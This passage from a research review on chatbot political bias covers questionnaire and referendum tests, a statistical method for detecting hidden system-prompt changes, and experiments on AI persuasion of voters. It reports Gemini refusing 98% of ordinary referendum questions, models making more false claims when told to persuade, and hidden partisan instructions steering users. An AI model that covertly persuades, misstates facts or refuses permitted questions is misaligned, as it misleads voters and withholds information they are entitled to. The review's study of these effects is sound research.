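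Both models are now old. They stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice test, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than its size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on similar grounds. The test's fixed options allow consistent comparisons between many models, and earlier research found the same direction of lean with other questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues accept that no single format is conclusive. They recommend testing models the way people use them, varying the wording, and limiting any conclusion to the setting of the test.

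### Swiss questionnaires and referendums

A model may also agree with a political idea in general but reject a law that would put it into practice. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with like-minded candidates. The models clustered to the left of the average of 184 members of parliament. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

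Barmettler then had nine leading models vote yes or no on 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, based on the government's short official summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these requests in German, which left eight models. Five of them agreed most with the Centre party. On Smartvote, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats an average of 4 percentage points more than with the Centre, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

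All eight models shifted away from the left. If each had been equally likely to shift in either direction, the probability of all eight shifting the same way would be 2 ÷ 2⁸, or about 0.8%. Exposure to more arguments cannot explain the shift, because the Smartvote questions came with arguments for and against and the short referendum summaries did not.

Barmettler suggests that models become reluctant to approve change when they see a concrete proposal. Grok 4.20 voted yes only 3 times and Mistral Large only 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where it was the conservative one. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that nearly always votes no will rarely agree with them, even if it has no preference between left and right. This explanation fits the other six models less well, because they voted yes about half the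 time.

The models may have looked centrist partly because they had memorised the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, and its training text probably included news of many of the results. Barmettler replies that knowing the results would not determine which party a model agrees with. This reply seems insufficient, because the centre parties usually win Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated the results would look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the voters on referendums held after a model's release, but the two models with published figures had only eight such votes each. The study is therefore good evidence that a questionnaire does not predict how a model will vote, but weaker evidence that models are centrists in practice.

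### Detecting a hidden change

Kröger and Barkett compare a chatbot's answers with its own earlier answers instead of with a questionnaire or other chatbots' answers. This can reveal a change the operator has not announced.

A small example shows how the method described at the start works. Suppose someone asks a chatbot the same question about policing four times on Monday and four times on Friday. The program turns each answer into a list of numbers, here just two, one for its emphasis on public order and one for its emphasis on civil liberties. (Real lists are much longer, and their numbers have no such simple meanings.)

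| Day | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (9, 1) | (8, 2) | (9, 3) | (10, 2) | (9, 2) |
| Friday | (7, 5) | (6, 6) | (7, 7) | (8, 6) | (7, 6) |

The program measures how far the two averages point in the same direction, using the cosine similarity, which is 1 if their directions are identical. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two averages. Both lengths here are √85, since 9² + 2² = 7² + 6² = 85, so the similarity is

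(9 × 7 + 2 × 6) ÷ (√85 × √85) = 75 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.88.

That figure means little alone, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. The program therefore mixes the eight answers and splits them into two groups of four. Only two of the 70 possible splits, the real one and the same one with the days swapped, give a similarity as low as 0.88. If nothing had changed, a result this extreme would have a probability of 2 ÷ 70, or about 2.9%. This is below the usual limit of 5%, so the program reports a change. With three answers a day, the lowest possible probability would be 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, so the program could never report a change.

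Kröger and Barkett used several questions and shuffled only answers to the same question. In one experiment, they rewrote Grok 4's published system prompt to give the model a conservative Christian outlook. The test detected the change in all 37 comparisons that involved the altered prompt and raised no false alarm in the 13 that did not. When they gave GPT-4o short religious instructions, the test missed 4 of 77 changes.

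The method does not show the direction of a change or detect a slant that was there from the start. Even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger an alarm. Someone who ran the test weekly for a year at a 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms (52 × 0.05 = 2.6) from a chatbot that never changed. The method could also miss a change that affects only subjects its questions don't cover. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so it is unclear how well the method would detect retraining or altered search results.

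### Whether neutrality is possible

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more basic objection to tests of political bias. It argues that political bias cannot be clearly defined, because "bias" usually means a departure from neutrality and political neutrality has no clear definition.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot can be completely neutral. A moderate answer is also a political position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They still think neutrality is worth approximating, because one system can depart from it further than another. Paired requests support their view, since a model that writes a detailed essay for one party and a few lines for the other treats them unequally, wherever the political centre is.

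It is harder to decide when an answer should present two sides at all. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for using the American military to conquer territory (that expansion could strengthen the economy), which helped Gemini count as balanced. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the Post's topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so demanding both sides would weaken facts or basic rights.

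Fisher and colleagues also warn that equal treatment can make a poorly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one. They tested this with questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights, which they thought a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers, while GPT-4o answered directly in 64.6%. By their standard Claude did worse, but it would have scored higher on a test that rewarded balance on every question.

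Separating facts from values avoids some false balance. Stray and colleagues asked people about policies such as carbon taxes, not about whether the climate is changing. A chatbot can give the scientific answer on climate change and then present arguments for and against a tax. However, many political questions mix facts and values, so someone has to decide which parts are settled.

Refusing every political question also has political effects. Fisher and colleagues point out that a refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Refusals can also depend arbitrarily on the language of a question and how much text comes with it. In Barmettler's study, Gemini refused 98% of the Swiss referendum questions when given only the short German summary, but 13% when given the full official text. In Romansh, which about 60,000 people regularly speak, it refused 54%.

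Stray and colleagues found that people's approval of answers with a paragraph for each side was, on average, less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took only their own side. This suggests that a company could make its chatbot more balanced without losing many users, but nobody has settled which standard of balance it should meet. Hall argues in *AI’s Political Architecture* that until better measures exist, technology executives effectively decide the ideological direction of their models.

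Fisher and colleagues suggest that companies publish a "political nutrition label" describing each model's leanings and where they might come from. They also propose neutrality through diversity, in which people can choose among chatbots with different and openly stated views, as they do among newspapers. Barmettler's Smartvote results show little such diversity. The 66 models, which came from five countries, differed less from one another on the main left-right scale than members of parliament within most Swiss parties did.

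## What a biased chatbot does to its users' opinions

A chatbot's political lean can change public opinion only if people ask it about politics and its answers change their minds. In October 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,273 American adults whether they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. Only 8% said they were, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the survey, gives the figure as 11% for adults under 50 and 4% for older ones. Among the 427 people in the sample who used chatbots this way, 76% looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

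Other polls gave broadly similar results, although their questions differed. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes another poll, in which 9% of voters had used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote. Many more people read AI-written text without asking a chatbot for it. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

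People who do ask often tell the chatbot which way they lean. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who sent Claude a picture of her ballot. Claude declined to choose for her, but recommended a candidate for mayor after she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies persuasion by AI, told the reporter that chatbots tend to mirror their users' biases. The model's own lean may matter less for users who reveal their politics than for someone who asks a neutral question about an unfamiliar subject.

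### Conversations with a partisan model

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model has a strong political lean and the user doesn't know it. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each person to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The liberal and conservative versions received hidden instructions with every message.

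In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, talked with the model about them, and then gave their opinions again. One topic was usually popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and the other with liberals, such as multifamily housing. Most people used the model like a search engine, and about 81% of first questions asked what the topic was.

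The researchers compared the opinion changes of people who had used a biased model with those of people who had used the neutral one. For Democrats, the conservative model multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about 2.7 on the conservative topics and 4.2 on the liberal ones. For Republicans, the liberal model cut those odds by more than half on the conservative topics. The liberal model had no detectable effect on the liberal topics for either party, perhaps because the neutral model also moved people to the left on those. These odds don't measure how far people moved.

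The second task shows the size of the effect more clearly. Participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the model and then made a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for people whose model had the opposite politics to theirs. An asterisk marks changes that differed from those in the neutral group at the 5% significance level.

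| Service | Democrats, conservative model | Republicans, liberal model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Education | −5.7* | +5.0* |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6* |
| Veterans | +5.5* | −1.8 |

Participants moved towards the views of a model that disagreed with their party, although only half of these changes are statistically clear. The task may have encouraged this, because the model commented on everyone's budget and 48% of participants asked for its opinion.

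Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. Of those who used a partisan model, 54% recognised that it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between how much their opinions changed and how much other users' did. However, the sample was too small to rule out some protection. The groups were also not randomly assigned, and people whom the model had persuaded may have been less likely to call it biased. People who said they knew more about AI than most changed their opinions less in a few of the comparisons. The researchers conclude that teaching people about AI could help, which goes somewhat beyond this evidence.

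The partisan models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but the conservative model's replies emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's emphasised equity and vulnerable residents. A reader looking only for manipulative language would probably have missed the difference.

The experiment is more like xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt than a bias learned from training text, because the researchers told the models which side to take. They measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so the study does not show whether the changes in opinion lasted.

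### Models that try to persuade

Larger experiments have measured how much a model can change people's opinions when it openly argues for one side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

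Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the last of the three experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by about 9. When the researchers recontacted participants a month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or what looked like facts. Models instructed to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, while those instructed to provide information and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The emphasis on information also reduced the share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed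 at first. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to provide more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. A developer who wanted a persuasive chatbot might therefore unintentionally get an inaccurate one.

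Chatbots moved opinions on candidates less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, similar models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month.

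In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, although they were instructed to stick to facts. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compares this with earlier findings that right-wing users of social media share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is unbalanced. Both explanations are compatible with a model learning from what each side has published, but the experiments did not examine training data.

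### Claude, Grok and campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared newer models with one another and with campaign advertisements. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two proposals: a $15 minimum wage and lower, in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side.

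In the first experiment, the models raised support for the tuition proposal by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. The advertisement lasted at most a minute, whereas a typical conversation contained over 600 words from the model. The models may therefore have been more persuasive partly because people spent more time with them.

The second experiment, in November 2025, always set the model against the participant's existing view. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

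| Model | Both directions | Towards the liberal position | Towards the conservative position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least. The combined figures are imprecise because the effects varied between issues, but on the minimum wage Claude's lead over Grok (16.7 points to 10.7) was about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking measures how well a model argues when instructed to, not how often it argues unprompted, so a model that is normally even-handed could still be the most persuasive when told to argue. Grok's well-documented slant may have moved fewer people than the same slant would have in Claude.

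All four models changed opinions more when they argued for the liberal position. This could mean that they argue better for that side, which would fit the lean in their training text. But only opponents of a proposal heard arguments for it, so the two directions involved different people, and Chen and colleagues could not separate the models' skill from the participants' openness to persuasion. They also failed to confirm that instructing a model to use information works best. That instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

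### Ordinary conversations

These experiments show what a chatbot can do in favourable conditions. The researchers paid people to discuss a political subject and, in most cases, instructed the model to change their minds. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the model would try to persuade them. Ordinary bias is milder, and most conversations with chatbots are not about politics. But the same bias can recur in answers to millions of people, who may not expect it.

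A few studies have tested models without instructing them to persuade. In an experiment in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured for that model. This is the most direct evidence that a model's ordinary political lean can influence users, although the researchers chose the subject of the discussion.

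Not all such influence is harmful. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans talk with six models about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The models' only instruction was to keep their names secret. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both. People may have changed their minds partly because they learned something, though different processes can produce similar results. Unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

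Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing a biased chatbot in daily life. They built a chatbot using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, such as one about jobs.

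Eight weeks of using the modified chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. On a simple question of support, the shift was about 1 percentage point, and the margin of error included zero. The researchers then had some people who had used the unmodified chatbot talk once with a model that openly argued against their view. This single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

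The main reason for the gap is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased chatbot had encountered basic income in a conversation. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end only 60% had encountered it. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average effect on those who did encounter it was 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark evidently changes opinions much less than a discussion does.

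The result is reassuring about controllers slipping a subject into unrelated conversations, as happened when Grok brought up South Africa, but less so about users who raise political questions themselves. Velez and colleagues also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which for some of them had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. The instruction moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. People who ask a chatbot about a candidate are more like these participants, although they aren't paid to have the conversation.

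### A small effect in a close election

Such effects could change the winner of a close election. Suppose that one million people vote, that 8% of them, or 80,000, ask a chatbot about the election, and that every chatbot leans towards candidate A. If this leads 1% of those who ask to switch from candidate B to A, then A gains 800 votes and B loses 800. The margin changes by 1,600 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. The chatbots would change the winner only if B would otherwise have won by less than that.

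The 1% is an assumption, taken from the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income. People usually hold firmer views on candidates, which would make the true figure smaller, but they may ask about candidates directly, which could make it larger. A high estimate would be 4%, because News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand as saying that about one in 25 Americans in the Harris and Trump experiment reported a change in voting intention. If 4% of the 80,000 switched to A, the margin would change by 0.64 points. But the participants in that experiment had just talked with a model that was campaigning. If only a third of the effect lasted until election day, the change would be about 0.21 points.

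The calculation also assumes that the chatbots all favour the same side. Grok and GPT recommended opposite parties in Convovo's election test, so their effects would partly cancel out. If three-quarters of the 80,000 used chatbots that favoured A and a quarter used ones that favoured B, the first estimate would fall by half, to 0.08 points. AI summaries in search results could raise the estimate, because far more people see them. People only read these summaries, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a persuasive 200-word message from GPT-4o had about 70% of the effect of a conversation. None of these experiments measured the effect of an ordinary search summary.

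### The effect of leaving things out

Researchers know much less about how a chatbot's omissions affect its users. Jason Lee (2026), writing for the Korean site Prism Agenda, describes an audit by the States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit. In the 2026 round, ChatGPT made no factual errors, but it left out the list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers to questions about candidates for governor. The audit did not measure whether this changed anyone's vote.

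A chatbot's bias could matter a good deal in a crowded race. One voter in the Inquirer's story asked Claude to help him choose among 61 candidates for governor of California, and filled in his whole ballot in under half an hour. He was unlikely to consider anyone Claude did not mention. Yamil Velez, who led the study of hidden persuasion, told the newspaper that chatbots probably benefit candidates who are more visible in the local press and on social media. This would be a bias against obscure candidates of any party.

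The persuasion experiments provide only indirect evidence about the effect of selective emphasis. Rand warns that even accurate arguments can "mislead by omission", and the partisan models in Fisher and colleagues' budget task worked partly by stressing some considerations over others. But those models also took a side, so the study cannot show what selective emphasis would have done alone. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested how a digital assistant's answers influence voters and calls this a powerful form of influence, but the study predates today's chatbots.

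A direct test of omission would give two groups the same accurate answer about an election, but leave a candidate or an argument out of one group's version. Researchers could then compare how the groups voted in a mock election and whether people noticed the gap. They could test the effect of the missing groups described earlier in the same way, by giving people sets of stories with and without Muslim weddings and then asking how many Muslims they think live in the region. None of the large persuasion experiments did this, so they provide little evidence about omission. Users may find an omission harder to notice than an argument, because the answer contains nothing for them to dispute.
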